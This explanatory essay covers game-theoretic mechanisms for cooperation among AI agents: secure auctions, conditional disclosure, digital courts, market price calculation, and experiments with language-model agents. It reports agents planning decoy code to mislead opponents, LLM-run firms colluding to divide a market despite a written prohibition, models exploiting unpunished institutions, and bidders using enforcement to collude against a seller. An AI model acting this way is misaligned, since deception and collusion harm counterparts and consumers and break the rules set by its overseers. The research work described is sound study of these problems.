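Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contracts with Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union sharply cut its support for sugar beet, the contracts needed to move to the farms where production paid best. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the auction they built for this purpose.

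The farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, because the bids revealed how productive they were and Danisco could use this when renegotiating their contracts. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and some of them served as security for farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been very expensive.

Instead, three parties formed what Bogetoft and colleagues call a "virtual auctioneer": Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the research project SIMAP, which developed the system. The 1,229 bidders stated how much they wanted to buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The bidders' computers split these numbers into encrypted shares so that none of the three parties, acting alone, could read a bid.

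On 14 January 2008, a representative of each party plugged in a USB stick with that party's secret keys and entered a password. Three laptops then used secure computation to find the price at which supply matched demand. They compared total supply and demand at a middle price, discarded half of the remaining prices, and repeated this about 12 times. Only the result of each comparison, the final price, and what each farmer would trade at that price became public. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

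Bogetoft and colleagues ran timed tests with random bids on the same equipment, but they didn't time the real auction. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, puts its computation at about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting shares. Talviste also reports that the system was used in later years.

Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) emphasises that the auction needed no trusted third party. Three organisations ran it together, and none of them could read the bids or compute the result alone. But any two could have combined their keys and read all the bids, and the system relied on all three to follow the protocol. The farmers only submitted bids, and Danisco still administered the contracts afterwards.

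### Telling only those who will cooperate

Secure computation can't show that a hidden bid is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider programs that can prove what they disclose. Such a program can reveal its private information or hide it, but it can't misrepresent it.

Being able to prove something doesn't always make it safe to reveal. In one of their examples, two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 2 has a strong army, but country 1 believes the army is probably weak and offers too little land. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, rejects the offer and goes to war, although both countries would be better off with a suitable division of the land.

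Conditional disclosure lets country 2 open its bases on the condition that country 1 is committed to the peaceful division and to leaving the weak point alone. In general, each program discloses its information only to programs that will cooperate. If one program deviates, the others share their information only with each other and punish the deviator.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach with shared randomness, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against the others' punishment, given its own private information. These include every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Earlier work without verified disclosure also required that the outcome give nobody a reason to lie. Robots that could prove their values would therefore not need the second-price rule. They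 could agree, for example, that the robot with the highest value gets the slot and pays half of that value, which is 5 for A.

The programs in this proof recognise only specific partners, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a more flexible program based on the ε-grounded FairBot. It runs the other programs to find out whether they would disclose their information and follow the agreement. With a small probability, it cooperates without completing these checks, so a deviator can gain slightly. The most it can gain is

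$$\bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2% of that payoff.

With more than two players, the programs, like those of Cooper and colleagues, need shared random numbers, one per level, to stop together. The process is sure to end once two numbers in a row fall below ε. With ε = 0.05, this takes hundreds of levels on average, so these programs would probably have to store their results too. They have no information about which level they are on, so they can't behave differently in a simulation.

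Sharing a program's code may also reveal the private information that the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module from the rest of the code. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't.

It is also unclear how a robot would prove what a charging slot is worth to it. Inspectors can count tanks, but a robot's code shows only the value that its designers assigned to the slot. As with the votes, a company could choose a false value.

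### Making the winner pay

Suppose all the robots agree that A has won and owes 7. If two robots turn up at the charging point, they block each other and each loses 1 on the wasted trip. Giving way is like waiting at the bridge, because if B expects A to turn up, B gets 0 by staying away and -1 by going. Paying is more like sweeping the ramp, because once A has charged its battery, it gains 3 if it pays and 10 if it doesn't.

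Matsushima and Noda point out that without enforcement, such an agreement is "just a recommendation", and nobody would pay voluntarily. If the robots expect this, the auction fails at the bidding stage. C can bid 1,000 for a slot worth 4 to it, because it doesn't intend to pay, and the bids no longer show who values the slot most. Making A pay first only moves the problem to the owner, who could take the money and give the slot to someone else.

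Conditional programs can solve this if the other robots act before A has charged. Each losing robot could run the rule "stay away if I can prove that the winner will pay; otherwise, go to the charging point and block it". A program that refuses to pay then gets at most 0, while one that pays gets 3. Blocking leaves the other robots worse off, but their programs already commit them to it. The proof is useful only if the program the others read also controls A's bank account.

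A deposit works even if nobody can read A's program. Suppose bids can't exceed 20. Each robot puts 20 into a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically. After the auction, the contract sends 7 from A's deposit to the owner and returns the rest. The three robots must deposit 60 in total to secure a payment of 7, because they deposit before anyone knows the price. The contract also can't keep B away from the charging point, since it controls only the money.

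Matsushima and Noda's *digital court* uses deposits to punish any broken promise, including one about physical actions:

1. The participants agree on a rule, make their deposits and then submit their bids outside the blockchain.
2. The owner provides the slot and the winner pays in ordinary money.
3. Each participant tells the smart contract who broke the agreement.
4. The contract fines anyone whom a majority of the others find guilty, and returns what is left of the deposits.

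If the fine is larger than anything a participant could gain by cheating, everyone has a reason to comply. Only the punishment has to run on the blockchain, which keeps costs down and keeps the details of the auction private.

The smart contract can't verify whether A paid, so it relies on reports from the other participants, who act as jurors. It could fine jurors who disagree, but then they might all tell the same lie. Matsushima and Noda prove that no contract can prevent this if the jurors care only about money, because a juror's payoff from the contract doesn't depend on whether A actually paid.

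Their solution relies on a few people who prefer to tell the truth. Jurors report a number from 0 (innocent) to 1 (guilty), and the contract fines them according to how far their numbers are from the other jurors' numbers. Suppose A is guilty, 3% of jurors are honest and report 1, and 1% are malicious and report 0. The other 96% only want to minimise their fines, so they report the average they expect. If they all report $m$, then

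$$m = 0.96m + 0.03 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0,$$

so $m = 0.75$. Anything above one half counts as a guilty vote, so the selfish jurors vote to convict. If malicious jurors were more common than honest ones, the selfish jurors would acquit A instead. Even when honest jurors are more common, a case can by chance have a malicious majority that convicts an innocent participant.

The digital court therefore still needs an operator to complete an auction, with jurors and a blockchain that enforces their verdict replacing the auctioneer. Everyone must also be able to check who paid and who gave way, whereas conditional programs require them to be able to read each other's code.

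The same enforcement can help bidders cheat a seller. Suppose two companies each value an item at 10, and the winner pays its own bid. Competition would normally push both bids up to 10. With a digital court, they can agree to bid 0 and have the winner, chosen by lot, pay the other company 5. Deposits of slightly more than 5 are enough to stop the winner from keeping everything. An ordinary court would refuse to enforce this agreement, but the digital court has no access to its terms.

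## A market whose prices each agent calculates

An auction has one seller, but in a market every agent can both buy and sell. Agents that know what everyone owns and wants can calculate the prices at which supply equals demand, then trade at those prices as if a market had set them.

Suppose company A owns one crate of apples and company B one crate of bread. Whatever the prices, A spends half of its wealth on apples and half on bread, while B spends a quarter on apples and three quarters on bread. If the crate of apples costs 1 and the crate of bread costs $p$, A's wealth is 1 and B's is $p$. A therefore buys half a crate of apples and B buys $p/4$. There is one crate in total, so

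$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{4} = 1,$$

which gives $p = 2$. A sends B half a crate of apples, worth 0.5, and gets a quarter of a crate of bread in return.

| | Apples | Bread |
|---|---|---|
| **A ends with** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **B ends with** | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This is a *market equilibrium*, meaning that each company has the goods it likes best among those it can afford, and nothing is left over. The companies can each do this calculation alone and arrange the same trade without a market or a message. But each has to know the other's wants to work out the prices, whereas a shopper only has to know the prices and their own wants.

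### Pretending to want less

Suppose A appears to spend three quarters of its wealth on apples, perhaps because its designers programmed it that way. The equation becomes $3/4 + p/4 = 1$, so the price of bread falls to 1. A ends with 0.75 apples and the same 0.25 bread as before, but pays half as much for the bread.

The amount of bread B sends doesn't change because B's whole wealth is bread, and B sells a quarter of it at any price. More generally, if A claims to spend a share $a$ on apples and B claims to spend a share $b$ on them, the price is $(1-a)/b$, A sends $1-a$ crates of apples, and B sends $b$ crates of bread. Each company's claim therefore determines only what it gives away, and both gain by claiming to want less of the other's good.

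The next table shows what happens if B also lies, claiming to spend only an eighth on apples. Economists use a *Cobb–Douglas* utility function to describe agents with fixed spending shares. Here it is $\sqrt{\text{apples} \times \text{bread}}$ for A and $\text{apples}^{1/4} \times \text{bread}^{3/4}$ for B. The table lists A's utility first.

| | B claims 1/4 (true) | B claims 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
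| **A claims 1/2 (true)** | 0.35, 0.68 | 0.25, 0.76 |
| **A claims 3/4** | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.31, 0.64 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which lying takes the place of defecting.

If B is honest, A can claim to spend nearly everything on apples and raise its utility by up to 41%. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) uses the same set-up to show that A can gain even more by claiming to want no bread at all. The price of bread then drops to zero, so B can't afford anything and A takes both crates, which raises A's utility from 0.35 to 1. A's utility grows by a larger factor when B spends a smaller share on apples, and that factor has no upper limit. This extreme case depends on each company owning all of one good. If both own some of each, neither can multiply its utility by more than about 1.44 in a market with two such agents and two goods.

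Changing the pricing rule doesn't remove the problem. *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) cites a 1979 theorem that when agents can pay each other in money, no rule can always do all three of the following: make honesty the best choice, produce the most valuable allocation, and have the payments add up to zero. The VCG mechanism achieves only the first two.

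A larger market helps much more. Suppose $n$ companies like A trade with $n$ companies like B, and only one A lies. With ten of each, claiming three quarters lowers the price only from 2 to 1.9. The liar ends with 0.75 apples but 0.13 bread, which is worse than it would get by trading honestly. The table shows the liar's best lie.

| Companies of each kind | Best share to claim | Gain in utility |
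|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 41% |
| 2 | 63% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 50.25% | 0.001% |

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that the gain always goes to zero when a market grows by adding copies of the same agents, and also when the market approaches a limit at which small changes in the agents cause only small changes in the prices.

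One of Watt's examples shows why the second condition matters. A seller has 100 crates. Ninety-nine buyers want one crate each and will pay up to 1, and the last buyer wants $2-p$ crates at price $p$. If everyone is honest, the price is 1 and the last buyer takes one crate. If that buyer instead claims to want one crate and to value it at almost nothing, the seller can sell all 100 only at a price near zero. The buyer then gets its crate almost free, and the same lie works in a market with a million buyers.

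The trick works because the other 99 buyers want no more than one crate each, however far the price falls. If they too wanted $2-p$ crates each, they would buy the last crate between them at a price of about 0.99. Watt proves that when demand responds steadily to price in this way, one agent's influence on the price shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of agents.

Some market-based rules give agents a second way to cheat. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) describes a market for assigning tasks in which each worker's budget depends on the preferences workers report. Adding workers makes the prices harder to manipulate, but a worker can still gain by manipulating the budgets.

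### More than one set of prices

The apple and bread equation has one solution, but some other markets have equations with several. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) gives an example. Suppose A and B each own ten crates of apples and ten of bread. A cares nine times as much about bread as about apples, and B the reverse. Each extra crate of a good is worth less to an agent than the one before, and an agent with 20 crates wants no more. In this market, supply equals demand at three different prices.

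| Price of bread in apples | A sends | B sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2.9 apples | 9.6 bread |
| 1 | 8 apples | 8 bread |
| 3.25 | 9.6 apples | 2.9 bread |

Both companies can solve the equations correctly and still disagree. If each picks the solution that suits it best, A sends 2.9 crates of apples, B sends 2.9 crates of bread, and each waits for 9.6 crates from the other.

They therefore have to share a selection rule as well as the pricing rule. "Take the lowest price of bread" favours A, while "take the middle price" treats them equally. But either rule requires finding all the solutions, and there may be many. Gauthier, Kehoe and Quintin (2022), in *Constructing Pure-Exchange Economies with Many Equilibria*, found a market with four consumers, four goods and 15 equilibria, and showed how to build one with eight consumers, eight goods and at least 255 equilibria.

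A market has a single equilibrium if its goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that when the price of one good rises, demand for every other good rises. Fixed spending shares satisfy this condition as long as every agent owns and wants some of each good. The "anything goes" theorems of the 1970s show that, without such a condition, agents with standard preferences can together produce almost any pattern of demand, including patterns with many equilibria.

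Approximate calculations can cause a mismatch even when the exact solution is unique. Suppose A and B each look for prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever is in short supply. Each stops once supply and demand for both goods match to within 2%. In the first apple and bread market, any bread price from 1.92 to 2.08 meets this condition. A starts low and stops at 1.92, so it sends 0.5 apples and expects 0.26 bread. B starts high and stops at 2.08, so it sends 0.25 bread and expects 0.52 apples. Each receives about 4% less than it expected. If their programs send goods only with proof that they will receive the full amount they expect, they don't trade.

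A stricter stopping rule doesn't always bring the agents closer together. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) distinguishes prices that nearly satisfy the equilibrium conditions, which can be far from any exact equilibrium, from prices that are near one. Prices near an exact equilibrium are apparently much harder to find in general, according to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008). The safest remedy is for all the agents to run the same program, with the same starting prices, stopping rule and rounding.

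*SPEEDEX* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2021) describes a digital currency exchange that solves the problem differently. Many computers each keep a copy of the exchange, and all trades in a batch take place at one set of prices. The exact prices are unique except for their scale, so nobody can choose a more favourable set, but the system can only approximate them. To save time, it runs several versions of its price search at once and uses whichever finishes first, which might differ between computers. The computer that proposes a batch therefore publishes its prices, and the others check the proposal instead of repeating the search.

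### Prices that are too hard to find

SPEEDEX handles tens of millions of offers in 50 currencies and usually finds prices in under a second. It can do this because each offer is simple, selling one currency for another at or above a stated rate. With richer preferences, the search for prices can become intractable, and that difficulty comes from the rule itself rather than from simulating other agents.

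Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities*, studied markets in which additional units of a good can be worth less to a buyer who already has enough of it. For example, a company might value each of its first three crates of bread at 5 and each further crate at 2. Even with only one such drop per good, finding a market equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

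PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A typical PPAD problem gives one end of a path that never branches and asks for another end. Another end must exist, and the next step is easy to work out from any point, but the path may be far too long to follow. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is among the hardest in the class, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

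Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and Chen and colleagues used this in their proof by turning any game from a hard class of two-player games into a market whose prices all lie between 1 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each price and rescaling gives the probabilities with which the players choose their actions in an approximate Nash equilibrium. A fast way to find the prices would therefore solve the games quickly too. It would also break some assumptions used in cryptography, according to *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021).

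Approximate answers are hard to find too. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete when supply and demand only have to match to within 9%. The result holds for both exchange markets and *Fisher markets*, in which buyers have fixed amounts of money to spend. A follow-up, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), raised the figure to 11% for Fisher markets.

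The follow-up also covers markets where buyers accept goods slightly worse than the best they could afford. Finding an equilibrium is still hard if an unproven conjecture about PPAD is true, and for a broad class of markets it is hard only if the conjecture is true. But there is a fast method if buyers accept goods worth at least half as much to them as the best they could afford. It chooses the allocation that maximises the product of the buyers' utilities, much as virtual bargainers maximise the product of their gains, and then finds prices to go with it.

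Prices are easier to calculate in many other markets. The table draws on lists in Chen and colleagues and in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025). "Easy" means that a fast method finds at least approximate prices.

| Market | Finding prices |
|---|---|
| Agents spend fixed shares of their wealth | Easy |
| Every crate of a good is worth the same to an agent as the last | Easy |
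| Goods are gross substitutes | Easy |
| The value of a good drops in steps, and the number of goods is small and fixed | Easy |
| The value of a good drops in steps, with many goods and agents | PPAD-complete |
| Agents need goods in fixed proportions, such as two batteries per robot | PPAD-hard |

"PPAD-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. All the hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular market in a hard class may still be easy to solve. Markets with gross substitutes are the most promising to simulate, because their prices are unique and easy to approximate.

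Prices can be harder to calculate for chores than for goods. Suppose companies trade chores such as sweeping ramps, and each further ramp is as much of a burden as the last. Prices in the equivalent market for goods are easy to calculate, but *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) places the chores problem among the hardest in CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD. Nobody knows a fast general method for CLS either.

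Checking proposed prices and trades is much easier than finding them. In the markets that Deligkas and colleagues studied, a fast method can verify that each agent gets the best goods it can afford and that supply matches demand. One agent could therefore do the search and publish the result for the others to check. If there are several equilibria, that agent can publish the one it likes best, and the others can't tell from checking it whether the choice was impartial.

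### Handing over the goods

Suppose A and B have both calculated a bread price of 2. Once B's quarter-crate of bread has arrived, A can send half a crate of apples as agreed or keep all of them. Keeping them raises A's utility from 0.35 to 0.5. B would also gain by keeping its bread if the apples arrived first. An auction winner that has already charged its battery has the same incentive not to pay.

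A false claim about preferences has a similar effect in this market. If A claims to spend 99% of its wealth on apples, it complies with the rule by sending only 0.01 crates, so enforcing delivery would not prevent this.

SPEEDEX locks whatever a trader offers while the offer is open, so the trader can't spend it elsewhere and then fail to deliver. The exchange's computers can do this because they control the accounts, but they can't lock a crate of apples in A's warehouse.

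Two programs that can read each other's code could trade without the exchange if each sent its goods only after proving that the other would send its goods too. This works only if the program B reads is the one that controls A's warehouse.

Companies that can't inspect each other's programs could split the trade into ten deliveries, each of 0.05 crates of apples for 0.025 crates of bread. If each company stops as soon as the other does, neither can lose more than one delivery. But each still gains by skipping the last delivery. If both expect this, neither has a reason to make the delivery before it, and so on back to the first. The same can happen with sweeping when the number of mornings is known.

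## Experiments with language-model agents

The results so far assume that agents calculate correctly and respond to payoffs as game theory predicts, but agents built on language models may do neither. Three studies have put such agents into games like the snowy ramps and the icy yard. In the first, the agents wrote programs that read each other's code. In the second, they could use mediators and contracts. In the third, they received a written rule, with and without enforcement.

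### Programs written by models

A program that cooperates only with cooperators has to predict what its opponent will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can make such predictions from code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the strategies to get the right answers.

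A name such as "Tit for Tat" could reveal the answer, so the researchers also tested a version with the comments deleted and the strategies' names masked, and another with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
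| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models clearly relied on the logic of the code and not just on names. But a robot that trusted o4-mini would misjudge about one opponent in eight, whereas DupocBot never sweeps for a robot that won't sweep for it. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell a program that always cooperates from one that punishes every defection, because "yes" is the right answer for both. The models may also have seen some of these strategies in training.

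In the second part of the study, pairs of agents wrote programs to play against each other. All the agents used Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. The agents could study the opponent's previous program and all earlier results while writing, and each program received the opponent's current code while playing.

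Each agent had one of three goals. Selfish agents had to maximise their own score. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, and their programs became simpler from stage to stage. The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage, then relied mainly on what the opponent had done. Tit for tat works in a ten-round match without reading any code. Because the study had no version in which programs couldn't read each other, it can't show how much of the cooperation came from open code and how much from repetition.

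The other game, the Coin Game, has fewer well-known strategies to copy. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but if a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. In this game, the programs grew more complex over most of the ten stages.

According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to make much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. They still didn't score much more than their opponents in either game. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds.

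One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the Coin Game chose its moves by a fixed rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. The plan also called for a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The published program contains neither and does not hide the simulation. A better disguise might have fooled a reader, but no agent could publish one program and run another, because the experimenters ran the same code that they showed to the opponent.

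Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kind of agent would spread if those that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, the selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The calculation compares only three kinds of agent, and a program that none of them wrote might do better.

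A smaller experiment dealt with CliqueBot's main weakness, which is that it cooperates only with identical programs. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents, without consulting each other, each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But both programs came from the same model, and the instructions suggested starting with cooperation and using tit for tat as a fallback. Rival companies' agents might use different models and instructions.

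Newer models have since replaced those in the study. All the experiments together cost less than $50, so repeating them should be cheap.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that don't require reading code. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't. Their makers have since released newer models. The researchers told every player to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

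Two of the four games have exactly the payoffs of the snowy ramps and of the icy yard with three robots. In the other two, sellers gain by undercutting each other, or an investor has to trust a partner to share the returns. The mechanisms were as follows:

- With repetition, the same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80%.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but players can see a partner's recent record. In a second version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
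- With a mediator, each player proposes a mediator that will act for anyone who delegates to it. The players vote on the proposals, then each decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- With a contract, the players propose and vote in the same way on a payment for each action. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

On the ramps, each robot that sweeps raises the combined payoff by 1, and in the yard each sack of grit raises it by 1/2. The cooperation rates in the table therefore follow from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. "After selection" means after the models that earned more had become more common.

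| Mechanism | Ramps, all models | Ramps, after selection | Yard, all models | Yard, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 98% | 33% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 41% | not calculated | 17% | not calculated |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 36% | not calculated | 10% | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
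| **Contract** | 84% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

*For repetition and reputation, later rounds count for less.*

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Most of the remaining cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time on the ramps and a fifth of the time in the yard. Agents aren't always so selfish outside such games. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

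Contracts worked best over all four games. They gave the players 80% of what they could gain by moving from universal defection to full cooperation. Mediators gave them 70%, repetition 59%, and reputation 32% or 23%, compared with 7% without a mechanism. In theory, each mechanism can support full cooperation (for reputation, the proof requires the longer records), but universal defection is still an equilibrium.

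The mediator did much worse in the yard than on the ramps. One reason is that the mediators GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed for the yard often gave players no good reason to delegate. Another is that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate even when they should have. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

Selection drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, and cooperation disappeared. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it drove out models that handled the mechanism badly, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated. The calculation changed only how common each model was, so no model learned anything.

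The experimenters' software counted the votes, made the mediator's moves and transferred the contract payments. A model could refuse to delegate or sign, but it couldn't back out after agreeing. These results therefore show that models will choose a binding institution and use it sensibly, but not that they would obey a vote if nothing bound them to it.

Repetition is closer to an institution that nobody runs, because it leaves every player free to defect in every round. The players only have to expect to meet again and remember what happened. Reputation also leaves them free to defect, but it needs a reliable public record, and the models used that record poorly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

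### A rule with and without enforcement

A written rule tests obedience more directly. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each firm decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk, but each could see the other's past results. They could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product.

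The researchers tested three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- In the first, the firms received no rule.
- In the second, each firm's prompt contained a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply to raise prices. Firms that broke the rule suffered no consequences.
- In the third, a program checked the firms' output each round and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

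The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. The two firms used the same model in half of the runs and different models in the rest. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt only | Rule with monitoring and fines |
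|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average score, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Two Grok-4 Fast firms** | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| **Two GPT-5 Mini firms** | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| **Two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms** | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written rule alone had no reliable effect. Severe collusion occurred in 40 of the 90 runs, compared with 45 without a rule. With the rule, the Grok firms colluded less, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more.

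Even with fines, the firms didn't simply fall into line. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any action. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect through deterrence. If $p$ is the probability of triggering sanctions, $S$ the expected loss from them and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from collusion, a firm has no reason to collude when

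$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

On the snowy ramps, where $\Delta\pi$ is 1, a court that detected only half of all violations would need a fine of at least 2.

The condition with the rule only in the prompt resembles an institution that nobody enforces, but it differs from the ones in earlier sections. The companies in the yard all benefit if they all follow the rule. To follow the notice, the two firms had to give up profits for the sake of consumers, so both gained if both ignored it. Programs that could read each other's code would have helped these firms collude rather than follow the notice.

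The notice also gave mixed signals. It told each firm to maximise its own profit, as did the rest of the prompt, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. It didn't tell the firms that their rivals had received the same text. The result is good evidence that a prohibition alone can't be relied on to stop a profitable habit, but weaker evidence about rules that agents would want each other to follow.

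The result in the third condition also can't be attributed to the fines alone, because firms in that condition received a new notice every round with their current status and advice to make more of both products. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much the advice changed the firms' behaviour. The program also penalised specialisation and market dominance, the same two things the score measures.

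### Who has tested compliance directly?

None of these studies had each model work out an institution's result on its own and then choose whether to comply. A brief search found no such test for a vote, an auction or a bargain, although several experiments come close.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Six agents using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game for 40 rounds. Each round, every agent received ten tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pool, which grew by half before the agents split it equally. Every ten rounds, the agents could propose rules and adopt them by majority vote. The simulation counted the votes, but nothing forced the agents to obey the rules.

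The agents voted for rules such as a minimum contribution of seven tokens. Niranjani and colleagues report a "stability score" that combines productivity, survival and free riding, with a maximum of about 0.6. It averaged 0.33 without rules and 0.38 with the rules the agents had chosen. The researchers don't report how often agents obeyed the rules.

Rules that the researchers found by automated search did better, at 0.47. These rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed paying to punish each other.

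Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter instead of growing. Contributing now made the group poorer, but they report that the rules from the search still led agents to contribute. The score was 0.48 with these rules, 0.51 without rules, and 0.54 with rules that agents had chosen for the new conditions.

These agents seem to have followed a written rule at their own expense, unlike the firms that colluded. The form of the rule may explain part of the difference. An agent can carry out "Contribute 10 tokens each round" immediately, while dividing a market is a pattern that develops over many rounds. The agents could also punish each other, so the rule had some enforcement.

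Two experiments use a shared fishery. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents vote on a fishing policy, then each decides how much to fish and whether to pay to punish others. This design leaves compliance to the agents, though they don't count the votes themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write laws as short computer programs, and the simulation runs the laws that pass. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down.

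Earlier work suggests that a model's response to missing enforcement depends on the situation. *PAVE* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free riders or one that didn't. Reasoning models systematically chose the one without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated. But in a simulated fishery without enforcement, only the most capable models kept the stock from collapsing. Repetition may explain the difference, since an agent that overfishes today has less to catch tomorrow.

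Emergence World, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents, was built partly to study whether agents keep shared rules without enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that in a town of ten Grok agents, all ten died within four days amid extreme violence. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived, although it was also very violent, while all ten in the GPT-5-mini town died with little violence. Survival is therefore a poor measure of whether agents obey rules.

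A direct test would have to separate mistakes from disobedience. If a robot goes to the ramp when the vote was for the bridge, it may have miscounted or ignored the result. Researchers could give several models the same ballots and have each record its own count before it acts. They could compare a rule that selects an equilibrium, as at the bridge, with one that requires a sacrifice, as on the ramps. They would also need a control with no rule, because copies of the same model often make the same choice anyway.
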